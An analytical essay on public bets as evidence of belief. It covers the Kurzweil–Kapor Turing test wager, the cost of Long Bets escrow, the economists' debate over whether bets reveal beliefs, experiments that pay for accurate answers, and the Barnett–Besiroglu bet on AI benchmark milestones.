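In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of its judges in five-minute chats. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the chatbot, posted a transcript and found it lacking. In a post reprinted by Integral Options (2014), he wrote that an era of premature announcements had begun. This is modest evidence of his sincerity, since he stood to gain from a looser standard, but he would have found it hard to claim victory anyway because only a session under the bet's own rules can settle it.

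Later language models did much better in controlled experiments. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran two of the best known. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge chatted with one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was a person. Judges decided that GPT-4 was a person 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once for five minutes and had to pick the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time.

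These designs resemble the two halves of the bet's test. The first asked for a verdict on each partner, and the second asked judges to compare a machine with a human. If three independent judges each had a 54% chance of taking the computer for a person, the computer would meet the bet's first condition about 56% of the time. But the bet gives each judge two hours, 24 times as long as in the experiments, which is enough time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game or wait for it to get bored. Kapor's side also helps to choose the judges and has an incentive to pick people who are good at catching machines, whereas the experiments used students and paid online participants. The results make a pass by 2029 much more plausible, but they don't show that the models of 2024 and 2025 could have passed.

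Metaculus' question about this bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), had drawn forecasts from 525 people by November 2025, and together they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. To win, he needs someone to hold the test as well as a machine that can pass it. Whoever calls an early session has to pay for it or raise the money, and the Long Now Foundation need not run more than two before the final session in 2029. A model could therefore be able to pass years before anyone convenes the judges. Unlike Levy's opponents, though, Kurzweil loses nothing if the machine arrives well before the deadline and the test comes late.

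### What a long wait costs

The Long Now Foundation runs Long Bets, a site for wagers that last at least two years. When it launched in 2002, Wired reported that the site's founders, Stewart Brand and Wired's own Kevin Kelly, hoped that staking money would make public forecasters more accountable. Each side puts up the same amount, at least $200, and the foundation normally invests the money and holds it in escrow until the bet is settled. The winner's chosen charity receives both stakes and half the investment income, and the foundation keeps the other half.

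Escrow deals with the problem Levy had with Kozdrowicki, but it creates an opportunity cost. Bettors on the site hand over their money on the first day, whereas Levy and his opponents kept theirs for ten years.

Jeff Kaufman (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, worked out how much this matters. In his example, someone claims that there will be talking horses in ten years, and a skeptic bets against it, each staking $1,000. If investments grow by 7% a year, the $2,000 earns about $1,934 over the decade. The foundation keeps half of that, so the winner's charity gets $2,967. If the skeptic had put the $1,000 in a donor-advised fund instead (an account that invests money for later gifts to charity), it would have grown to $1,967. Winning therefore adds $1,000 to what the skeptic's charity receives, and losing costs it $1,967:

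break-even probability = 1,967 / (1,967 + 1,000) = 66.3%

The bettors put up equal sums, but because of the delay and the fee, each effectively risks almost twice what they could gain. In general, if a dollar left invested would grow to G dollars by the end of the bet, the break-even probability is G / (G + 1). Kaufman finds that a bettor who is 60% confident breaks even at 6 years, one who is 75% confident at 16, and one who is 90% confident at 32. For 99% he gives 75 years, although the formula gives about 68.

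Gwern Branwen was harsher in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* in 2017. He noted that the site invested conservatively, and guessed that the charity's share of the growth was at most 3% a year, compared with 7% from a stock market index. With those figures, the bettor's chance of winning a bet lasting t years must exceed 1.07ᵗ / (2 × 1.03ᵗ). The table compares the confidence a bettor needs under each set of assumptions.

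| Length of bet | Kaufman: stakes earn 7%, site keeps half the income | Gwern: charity's share of growth is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 53% | 54% |
| 5 years | 58% | 60% |
| 10 years | 66% | 73% |
| 15 years | 73% | 89% |
| 18 years | 77% | 99% |
| 27 years | 86% | not worthwhile even at 100% |

The bottom row shows 27 years, the length of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. At 7% a year, $10,000 grows to about $62,000 in that time, so on Kaufman's assumptions each man was risking $62,000 of charitable money to gain $10,000. On Gwern's assumptions, even a bettor who knew the outcome should have declined the bet. Traders in prediction markets face a similar cost when they buy contracts on distant events.

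The bet doesn't show that both men were at least 86% confident. It would only if they had bet to raise money for charity, and publicity for their argument is a likelier motive. The calculation also treats money that goes to the opponent's charity as worthless. Suppose the skeptic in Kaufman's example thought the opponent's charity did half as much good per dollar as their own, and that the opponent would otherwise have given nothing. The break-even probability would then fall from 66% to 33%, and the skeptic might reasonably bet on an outcome they thought unlikely.

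Warren Buffett, the site's most famous bettor, did not use its investment fund. He bet Ted Seides, of the investment firm Protégé Partners, that an S&P 500 index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years from 2008. According to Gwern, the original $640,000 went into a Treasury bond, which was worth $1 million by 2012, and then into shares of Buffett's own company. Seides conceded in May 2017.

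### Confidence above 50%

Because the stakes were equal, Kurzweil's bet implied only that he thought he had at least a 50% chance of winning, before any allowance for delay, and the site gave him no way to show greater confidence. Staking $90,000 against Kapor's $10,000 would have implied at least 90%. Raising both stakes by the same proportion would have increased his possible loss without changing the break-even probability.

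The rule also prevents some bets between people who disagree sharply. Gwern points out that two people who give an event 40% and 60% can bet at equal stakes, while two who give it 50% and 100% can't, although they are further apart. Someone at 60% and someone at 95% can't either, because both would want to bet that the event will happen. They could bet at any odds with a break-even probability between 60% and 95%.

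Sending the winnings to charity also weakens the evidence of sincerity. Neither bettor gets the stake back, even by winning, so a person who already meant to give away $10,000 risks only the choice of recipient. Losing that choice still matters to anyone who cares about the recipient, but it is a smaller loss than Levy risked when he put up half a year's pay.

Many people who posted predictions on the site without finding an opponent had risked even less. A prediction cost $50 to publish, and its author did not have to put up a stake until someone agreed terms. Publishing a prediction implied that its author thought it at least 50% likely to come true. Yet among the predictions that had expired, Gwern counted more than three false ones for every true one. Some authors were presumably overconfident, and others may never have expected to bet. In April and May 2017 he offered to bet against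 four of the open predictions, including one that self-replicating manufacturing machines would be commonplace by 2020. One author began negotiating new terms. Gwern recommended that the site allow unequal stakes, invest in a stock index and perhaps collect the minimum stake in advance, or else close.

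## Whether bets reveal beliefs: the economists' dispute and the experiments

On 1 November 2012, five days before the US presidential election, the statistician Nate Silver offered to bet the broadcaster Joe Scarborough $1,000 that Barack Obama would win. Silver ran FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting blog on *The New York Times* website. He had recently put Obama's chance at 73.6% and then at 80.9%, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*. Scarborough, a former Republican congressman who hosted *Morning Joe* on MSNBC, considered the race a toss-up and called people who disagreed ideologues and jokes. Under Silver's terms, quoted in Rieder (2012), *Score This One for Nate Silver*, the loser would give the money to the American Red Cross. Scarborough suggested that they both donate at once, and Silver raised his offer to $2,000, according to Mediaite's *NY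 Times’ Public Editor Deems Nate Silver’s Wager On Obama Win ‘Inappropriate’*.

With equal stakes, the break-even probability was 50%, the same as Scarborough's "toss-up." He could expect no gain or loss on average, so he could decline the bet without contradicting himself, and doubling both stakes didn't change that. Silver could have tested him better by staking $2,000 against Scarborough's $1,000, which would have raised Silver's break-even probability to 66.7%. At his own estimate of 80.9%, Silver would still have expected to gain $809 − $382 = $427. At 50%, Scarborough would have expected to gain $1,000 − $500 = $500, so a refusal would have been much harder to explain.

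Obama won, but accounts differ on whether Scarborough had lost a bet. HuffPost (2012) wrote of his "lost bet" and reported that he had announced a donation to Hurricane Sandy relief in Silver's name. TheWrap names the charity as AmeriCares. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Silver mettle*, Scarborough refused the bet and Silver gave $1,000 to charity. None of these accounts describes Scarborough agreeing to Silver's terms, so the magazine is probably right that he refused, which would make his donation voluntary.

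### A tax on bullshit

Margaret Sullivan was the public editor of Silver's newspaper, the *Times*, and her job was to criticize the paper on readers' behalf. She wrote in *Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense* (2012) that the offer was inappropriate for a *Times* journalist. She thought it would also help critics who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan trying to sway the election. Rieder replied that backing a forecast with cash is no more partisan than publishing it. CJR's *Audit Notes* (2012) said she was probably right on the narrow point, but that it hardly mattered.

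Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, defended Silver in the Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued mainly that willingness to bet signals honest belief, because people who mean what they say expect to lose less money by betting. A pundit who risked $800 to win $200 on Obama would expect to break even if he really gave Obama an 80% chance, but to lose $300 if he privately thought the chance was 50%.

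Tabarrok also answered the charge of partisanship. He argued that at the odds Silver's model implied, then between 3 and 4 to 1, Silver should have been willing to bet either for or against Obama and let a coin toss decide which. He thought it would be even better for the *Times* to stake part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which one only after the election, so that he would have no financial reason to prefer either candidate.

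This defense would be good for a different bet, but Silver had offered to back Obama at even odds, which gave him a $1,000 interest in the result. Sullivan's complaint about appearances therefore still holds, although Silver already had a much larger interest in an Obama victory because his reputation depended on the forecast.

The coin toss also gives a weaker incentive for honesty than Tabarrok suggests. In the psychologist's procedure that Gillies describes, an opponent picks the side and can exploit a dishonest quotation. A coin can't do that. If Silver believes the probability is p but quotes q, his average gain as a share of the combined stakes is

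½(p − q) + ½(q − p) = 0

whatever he quotes. Only the risk changes. The average of his squared gain or loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. With combined stakes of $1,000 and a true belief of 80%, an honest quotation gives a typical swing of $400 (the square root of that average). Quoting either 60% or 100% raises it to about $447. A forecaster who dislikes risk should therefore be honest, but the penalty for exaggerating is small, and a forecaster who doesn't mind risk faces none.

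### Noah Smith's pizza bets

Six months later Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, agreed that people should bet on their macroeconomic claims but denied that an observer could infer their beliefs from the bets. He argued in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that a bet is an asset like any other, and its risk depends on what else its holder owns. He had made two bets, for pizza dinners, on whether US inflation would exceed 5% by 28 July 2015.

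In the first bet, Smith backed high inflation and the economist Brad DeLong gave him 50-to-1 odds. The break-even probability was 1/51, or 2.0%, so anyone who saw only this bet would infer that Smith put the chance of high inflation above 2.0%. In the second, Smith bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay under 5%, and gave him 25-to-1. That break-even was 1/26, or 3.8%, so anyone who saw only the second bet would infer that Smith put the chance below 3.8%. Rice (2015), in *Betting odds*, works out the combined result, with one dinner as the unit:

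| | Inflation exceeds 5% | Inflation stays under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with DeLong | +50 | −1 |
| Bet with Chovanec | −25 | +1 |
| Smith's total | +25 | 0 |

Smith's average gain was 25 dinners multiplied by the probability of high inflation, so it couldn't be negative. He could have made the same pair of bets whether he put that probability at 0.1% or 90%. Someone who knew about both bets but interpreted each separately would conclude, without grounds for either bound, that he put it between 2.0% and 3.8%.

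The two bets offset each other only if they had the same resolution criterion. *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!* (DeLong, 2014) reprints Smith's contract with DeLong, which has a condition that Smith's post leaves out. For Smith to win, core inflation (which excludes food and energy) had to exceed 5% over twelve months while unemployment averaged at least 6%. If his bet with Chovanec had no unemployment condition, Smith would have owed 26 dinners after a year of high inflation and low unemployment, one to DeLong and 25 to Chovanec.

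DeLong's contract also stated that nobody should take Smith's acceptance as a sign of confidence in the economists who were warning about inflation. Smith later wrote that he had made the bet largely to publicize how low inflation was and to have an excuse to eat at Zachary's Pizza in Berkeley. He stood to lose about $20, and the publicity and dinner were worth that to him. So even the first bet alone would have misled an observer about his beliefs, for reasons unrelated to hedging. In October 2014, DeLong put core inflation at around 1% a year in the two latest months. The remaining ten months would have had to average more than 5.8% for Smith to win.

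Smith's general point holds even without a second bet. If he had savings in cash, which inflation would erode, he might have backed high inflation as insurance while thinking it very unlikely. Such a motive substantially distorts the inferred probability only if the event would greatly change the bettor's finances. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a bettor, and inflation would leave them 5% poorer, each dollar would then matter about 5% more to them. That lowers the break-even probability at DeLong's odds from 1.96% to 1.86%. If inflation would halve their wealth, the break-even falls to 0.99%.

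People also hedge against disappointment. Smith said he might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president so that he would have some consolation if she did. A reader in LessWrong's discussion of his post was reminded of Stephen Hawking's bet against the existence of black holes. If they existed, Hawking would be too proud of his work on them to mind paying, and if they didn't, winning would be some comfort for the wasted years. Another reader, who had landed an unusually good job, considered buying options that would pay if the company's shares fell. He feared the company would go bankrupt, but he wanted the options because he would lose his job if it did, and he might have wanted them even if he had thought bankruptcy unlikely.

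Experimenters face the same problem. Smith notes that finance researchers measure subjects' beliefs by asking them for side bets on asset prices, and that a subject can use the side bet to insure an investment made elsewhere in the experiment. Researchers can prevent this by having one group invest and another predict. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and colleagues, 2010) compared a design that allowed hedging with one that ruled it out. It concluded that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent, though many subjects hedged when the opportunity was easy to see and well worth taking. This suggests that Smith's pair of bets shows what a finance-minded blogger can arrange rather than what most bettors do.

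### Cowen's case for portfolios

Smith ended his post with a tweet by Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok: "I say portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing." Cowen had been defending people who refuse to bet since at least 2009, when the economist Greg Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman to bet on the Obama administration's growth forecast. In Marginal Revolution's *Must you bet your views?* (2009), Cowen argued that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas. He thought that a prolific blogger has opinions on hundreds of subjects, which hundreds of readers may want to bet against, and should be free to turn them all down. He added that a commentator's investments are the "real bets", yet nobody thinks commentators have a duty to publish those.

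By 2013 he had extended the idea of a portfolio to most of a person's life. In a post that appears alongside Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), he wrote that the way to find out what people really think is to look at whom they married, how much they spend and how they use their time.

He also argued that people don't make small bets for the money. Most people rarely adjust their investments, which suggests that they are nearly indifferent between a wide range of portfolios, and a small bet leaves them within that range. He concluded that they must be betting to express something, much as people support a basketball team. Caplan is known for the theory of rational irrationality, which holds that people think more carefully when mistakes would hurt them more. Cowen used this theory against him, arguing that if it is right, a trivial bet is poor evidence of someone's considered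 opinion.

This explains the pizza bets well but not Levy's chess bet, because Levy staked more than half a year's pay. Even for small bets, Cowen's conclusion doesn't quite follow. He says the reward is pride, but someone who wants the pride of winning has a reason to pick the side they expect to win. The bet is misleading only when the pride comes from loyalty to a side or from being seen to bet at all.

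### What the replies established

Caplan disputed the claim that portfolios reveal beliefs in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, on his blog Bet On It. If they did, he argued, Cowen and Smith should be able to list a stranger's opinions from the stranger's investments, and nobody can do this. Portfolios also change very little. Caplan wrote that Cowen changes his mind a hundred times a day but has followed the same simple investment strategy for years.

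Cowen had already conceded much of this. In 2009 he wrote that his buy-and-hold investments didn't necessarily reflect his views on any given day, and that he thought it legitimate to keep the two separate. Caplan calls this mental accounting, the habit of treating one's money and decisions as if they were in separate compartments. From this he draws the opposite conclusion to Smith's. People may hardly consider inflation when they choose a pension fund, but they do consider it when someone asks them to bet on it.

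Tabarrok argued in *Bets and Beliefs* that portfolios would reveal beliefs completely if trading were free and an asset existed for every possible future. But there are far more possible futures than assets, so people with many different beliefs could hold the same portfolio. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, published on Bet On It, Caplan gives the example of an index fund. Its owner is betting on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the price of risk all at once, and only to the extent that they affect share prices.

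The same scarcity of assets limits Smith's objection. Smith could hedge because DeLong and Chovanec were offering very different odds on nearly the same event, but most personal bets cannot be offset this way. Tabarrok had once bet Caplan on how a particular expert would answer a question, and neither of them could have hedged that bet in any market.

Cowen's other challenge, which Caplan calls the "nuclear option", is to ask why anyone with such good foresight hasn't made a fortune in the markets. Caplan's reply, on Econlib, uses a forecast that unemployment will fall to 4% by January 2022. Share prices may already reflect that forecast, in which case someone who believes it has no reason to buy shares. They still have a reason to bet against a person who disputes it. (The same difficulty affects attempts to infer AI timelines from people's investments.)

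Caplan and Tabarrok clearly had the stronger argument about portfolios. A narrower version of Smith's claim still holds, because an observer does need to know about any offsetting bets and any large exposure to the event, but not about every share the bettor owns.

Eli Dourado, another economist in the dispute, raised an opposite complication in *Some points on betting*. He noted that people who argue in public already have a lot to lose from being wrong, because their careers would suffer. Betting on their own views adds to that risk, so under portfolio theory they should bet against themselves. Someone who still backs their own claim is therefore giving slightly better evidence of belief than the odds alone imply. Dourado thought the expected winnings should often outweigh the extra risk, so a refusal to bet still carries some information.

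### Whether a duty to bet discourages ideas

Caplan partly accepted that a duty to bet has drawbacks. His first reaction to Cowen's phrase was that such a duty would tax only false ideas. He then allowed that it might also tax thinking out loud, and finally decided that it would tax thinking out loud combined with refusing to back down when listeners object. On that view, people can speculate freely as long as they withdraw claims they won't defend.

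Dourado was less sure. He suspected that people who expected to be challenged to bet would retreat to conventional opinions, which nobody would challenge. Some unfounded claims turn out to be true, and a society that produces many of them might find the truth sooner, even if it wastes time on the rest. He also sympathized with Cowen's practical complaint, since he often received belligerent or eccentric challenges himself and Cowen had more than twenty times as many Twitter followers.

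Cowen had pointed out that science, journalism and business have long succeeded without personal bets, and accused advocates of betting of enjoying other people's comeuppance. Robin Hanson, also of George Mason, was suspicious of this complaint. In *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, on Overcoming Bias, he compared institutions that resist being checked to a restaurant that hides part of its kitchen from an inspector, and argued that one should first suspect a private motive. He also asked why academics and bloggers should gain status by speculating about important questions if it were harmful to encourage people to express their beliefs accurately.

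Hanson's analogy is fair to a pundit who repeats a precise forecast for years and won't name terms for a bet, but not to someone with hundreds of challengers. A kitchen has to admit only the inspector, while Cowen would have to accept a bet from everyone who challenged him. Neither argument affects what an accepted bet shows. Even if Cowen is right that nobody has a duty to bet, he could still be wrong that bets reveal only personality. What can be inferred from a forecaster's silence is a separate question, and the AI critic Gary Marcus's challenges are a better case for examining it.

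The advocates of betting did not bet very often themselves. When a reader asked them why, Caplan answered that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth" (Carden 2013). The economist Art Carden offered to bet on whether public intellectuals would have a betting norm in ten years, but immediately faced the question of how anyone would tell whether such a norm existed.

Cowen also worried that betting makes people cling to their positions, a concern he raised after losing a bet on unemployment to Caplan. Readers on Econlib (2016) disagreed about this. One pointed out that bettors who change their minds can buy their way out or hedge part of the bet with someone else. Another thought they would be embarrassed to revise an opinion they had staked money on. Both can be true, since bettors can get out, but doing so means admitting a mistake in public. A bet is evidence of what the bettor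 believed when making it, but that belief may not have lasted until the bet was settled.

Caplan later took a fairly modest position in Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*. He says that a single bet proves nothing and only counts somewhat in the winner's favor, while a long record of winning is a strong sign of good judgment. But he still maintains that people who refuse all bets know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. That claim is much stronger, and Cowen's practical reasons for refusing are enough to refute it.

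### Paying people for correct answers

Tabarrok thought the dispute was partly empirical. He wrote that even small bets change what people say, but he didn't name a study. Political scientists have tested a similar claim by paying survey respondents for correct answers.

In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may hold different beliefs, or some of them may be cheerleading, giving an answer they doubt because it flatters their party. Paying respondents for accuracy gives cheerleaders a reason to stop, but sincere respondents have no reason to change their answers. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of the gap between the parties was insincere from how much it shrinks when they pay for accuracy.

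Bullock, Gerber, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two such experiments. In the first, they told a randomly chosen group that correct answers would improve their chance of winning a prize, and the average gap between the parties fell by about 55%. In the second, they paid online workers small sums for each correct answer, and the gap fell by about 60%. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%.

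The payment for "don't know" matters because, when only correct answers pay, a respondent with no idea of the answer gives up little by choosing the partisan one. Suppose a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 30 cents. A respondent who is less than 30% sure of their best guess does better by admitting ignorance. Part of what had looked like partisan belief was apparently a lack of any belief. Public bets have no equivalent payment, so a pundit who has no idea whether a forecast is right can decline the bet but earns nothing by admitting that.

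Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) got a similar result in *You Cannot Be Serious*. They asked nationally representative samples about economic conditions, and small payments for accuracy cut the partisan bias in the answers by about half. In a follow-up experiment, asking people to answer accurately, without paying them, also reduced the bias.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that people were lying before. Payment may make them think harder and reach an answer they otherwise wouldn't have. It may also make them guess what the researchers will mark as correct. A respondent who believes that the government falsifies its unemployment figures can still collect the money by giving the official figure. Bettors face the same choice because they are predicting how a judge will apply the resolution criterion, and the judge's ruling may not match what they believe about the world.

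Later studies found less insincerity. Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, studied the rumors that Obama was a Muslim and that people in the federal government knew about the 11 September 2001 attacks in advance. He tried several ways of discouraging insincere answers, but almost as many people endorsed the rumors as before. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, paid for correct answers and let respondents look up information before answering. Payment narrowed the partisan gap only modestly and did not change which sources people consulted. Partisans still chose congenial sources and seem to have believed what they read.

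These studies asked about different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Cheerleading may well account for half of the disagreement about an inflation figure that few people remember, but very little of the professed belief in a rumor that people have heard for years. The studies support Tabarrok's claim that small stakes can change what people say, and count against Cowen's suggestion that such stakes are too trivial to matter. A reward for accuracy can discourage people from saying what they don't believe, but it does much less to change the answers of people who are sincerely wrong.

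### Real money and play money

In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a rough probability. If people forecast well only when they had money at risk, real-money markets should be clearly more accurate than markets that use points.

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and colleagues, 2004) compared prices on TradeSports, where traders used real money, with prices on NewsFutures, where they used play money. Over 208 games in the 2003 American football season, the two sets of prices were about equally accurate, and both did better than nearly all of the individuals who entered a forecasting contest on the same games. The researchers suggested that two effects had canceled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but a rich trader can bet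 any amount of it foolishly, whereas traders can accumulate play money only by forecasting well.

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets*, found, however, that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for events other than sports. One possible reason is that payment matters more on dull questions, since few people follow economic statistics for pleasure the way football fans follow their teams. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of money, because the sites also had different traders.

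Atanasov, Rescober, Stone and colleagues (2017) avoided that problem in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* by randomly assigning more than 2,400 forecasters either to trade in a market or to state probabilities for 261 geopolitical events. The researchers graded the stated probabilities by Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. (An honest quotation in Tabarrok's coin toss minimizes the expected value of this score.) Market prices beat a simple average of the stated probabilities. However, when the researchers let forecasters work in teams, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for underconfidence, the stated probabilities beat the market. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

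In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) required traders to state a probability before every trade. When the researchers used similar methods to combine these probabilities, the results were at least as accurate as the market prices. Stated probabilities and prices together were more accurate than prices alone, so the statements contained information that the trades had missed. This counts against the view that only bets are informative, at least where forecasters know that their accuracy is being scored.

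### From football games to forecasts for 2040

None of these results transfers easily to forecasts many years ahead. The survey respondents answered questions that already had answers, the football traders learned the result within days, and most of the geopolitical questions closed within a year. A distant payment also gives less reason to be careful than the same sum paid immediately, because waiting has an opportunity cost.

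The loss of feedback is probably more serious. NewsFutures could shift influence toward its better forecasters because it settled contracts on more than 200 games in a few months. Someone who forecasts AGI by 2040 may have no comparable result to learn from until then, and nobody can weight their forecast by their record on similar questions. Betting real money can show that a forecaster is serious about 2040, but not that they are good at predicting events so far ahead.

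A few cents may be enough to get a survey respondent to give up the brief private satisfaction of a partisan answer, but not to get a well-known pundit to give up publicity. Forecasters can get paid sooner and get more feedback by betting on something measurable within a year or two, such as a test score, but they are then betting on a proxy.

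## Bets on what AI systems could do: benchmarks, exams and olympiad mathematics

In April 2022 a LessWrong post claimed a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett, who researches trends in AI, and Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Because "extremely dangerous" is hard to define precisely enough to settle a bet, they used test scores and other measurable achievements as proxies.

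### Seven milestones and two sets of odds

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

- An AI system scores above 80% on every one of the 57 tasks in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- An AI system scores above 90% on MATH, a set of high school competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI system solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single answer to each.
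- An AI system performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for pre-university students.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing power that would cost $1 billion from a cloud provider.
- A robot washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, without breaking any and almost as fast as a person.
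- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of these would happen by the deadline. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their favor for 1 January 2030, so an opponent who chose the later date had to stake $1,500 to win $500. For the opponent, who was backing two or more milestones, the break-even probabilities were:

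- by 2026: 500 / (500 + 500) = 50%
- by 2030: 1,500 / (1,500 + 500) = 75%

The two versions require about the same rate of progress. If an event has a 50% chance of happening in the first three and three-quarter years, and stays equally likely from year to year, it has about a 76% chance of happening over the full period to 2030.

The opponent needed only two of the seven milestones to win, which made winning easier. If the milestones were independent and equally likely, the opponent would break even on the even-odds bet if each had a 23% chance, and on the 2030 bet if each had a 34% chance. But a general advance in AI would tend to bring several milestones at once, and a general slowdown would delay them all, so each would need a higher chance for the opponent to break even.

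### Whether the bet contradicted the claim

Some readers objected that neither bet contradicted the post. Its author had claimed only "more than 30%", and someone who gave two milestones a 40% chance could agree with that and still refuse both the 50% and the 75% bet. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give two of the milestones a much higher chance.

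The post gave no probability for the milestones, so the readers were right about the logic, but Barnett was probably right about what its author believed. The author retracted the post and said they would probably take the 2026 version at even odds. They added that some of the milestones were poor proxies for their view. They expected the danger to come from AI that was extremely good at writing software, and such AI might arrive while self-driving cars and household robots still struggled to interpret video.

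The bet was also weaker evidence of Barnett's own timelines than many readers assumed. The 2030 version was profitable for him on average if his side had more than a 25% chance of winning. At a 40% chance, for example, his side's average gain would have been $600 − $300 = $300. When he announced that he had taken the bet, he wrote that he expected to lose. One reader argued that such an offer implied short timelines. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI changing the economy. He had chosen benchmarks partly because they were acceptable both to people who expected a sudden takeoff and to those who expected a gradual one.

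### Why only two people took it

Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. A reader later wrote that dozens or even hundreds of LessWrong members with short timelines must have seen the offer, and wondered whether so few took it because what they believed differed from what they said. Barnett thought most people hadn't realized how easy some of the benchmarks were, which took some digging to find out.

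The number of takers is very weak evidence of how many people would have bet, because Barnett and Besiroglu had offered up to $1,000 in total and these two bets used all of it. Helm-Burger asked for the whole bet and got half because someone else had taken the rest. Another reader wanted to bet against them but thought others had already taken the bet. Another accepted the 2030 version on condition that a deliberate slowdown by the major labs would void it, but never settled terms.

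Some people also had reasons to refuse the bet that didn't depend on the milestones. The 2030 version could return at most 33% over almost eight years, or about 3.8% a year, which one critic compared unfavorably with an index fund. But the published terms did not require escrow, so a bettor could have left the money invested. The same critic pointed out that people can't use their winnings if they are dead, which is a much bigger problem for bets on the end of the world.

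### Conceding before the deadline

Around the middle of 2022, Google's Minerva model scored more than 50% on MATH, where the previous best result had been 6.9%. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These were the break-even figures for his side, so he no longer expected to gain from either bet. By November he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, within days of the release of GPT-4, Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both men paid.

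Barnett did not think he had lost yet when he conceded. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but it was unclear whether it had scored above 80% on all 57 tasks. He wanted to settle the matter and avoid years of people declaring victory early. By conceding, he put money behind a forecast that he would lose, and his payment was rather generous. If he still gave his side a 10% chance in the 2030 bet, waiting meant a 90% chance of losing $500 and a 10% chance of winning $1,500, for an average loss of $300. Paying the full $500 was therefore $200 worse than waiting. One of the winners accepted the early payment but reserved the right to reverse it if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

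Barnett published his estimates of his chances of winning as they fell, then paid almost three years early on one bet and almost seven years early on the other. Cowen had worried that betting makes people cling to their positions. Barnett's is only one case, but it shows that a public bet can also give someone a reason to keep checking whether they are still right.

In a retrospective, Barnett reviewed each milestone and found that he had misjudged nearly all of them. The table lists his verdicts alongside the evidence the terms required.

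| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The trend pointed to 90% within a few years, and guessing alone scores 25% | Published scores above 80% on every task |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems were routine | A published score, with no calculator and no test problems in the training data |
| APPS | Incorrect programs could pass all the tests | A published score based on one answer per problem |
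| IMO gold | Others may have exaggerated the difficulty | A clear demonstration on problems the system had not trained on |
| $1 billion training run | Computing power was doubling every six months, easily fast enough | A credible estimate for one model |
| Dish robot | He had probably been right | A video or report that gives speed and an error rate below 1% |
| Tesla | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives | Tesla's own figures, counting mistakes that a human driver prevented |

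His worst mistake was about MATH. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as a very hard test. He downloaded the problems only after Minerva's result, and found that many were simple calculations. The 6.9% record came from a version of GPT-2, which was old and small by 2022, so it didn't reflect what the best models could do. He had also failed to extrapolate trends that anyone could look up. One reader disagreed that the targets were so easy, noting that ordinary people score about 35% on MMLU and experts about 90%, so 80% was a high bar.

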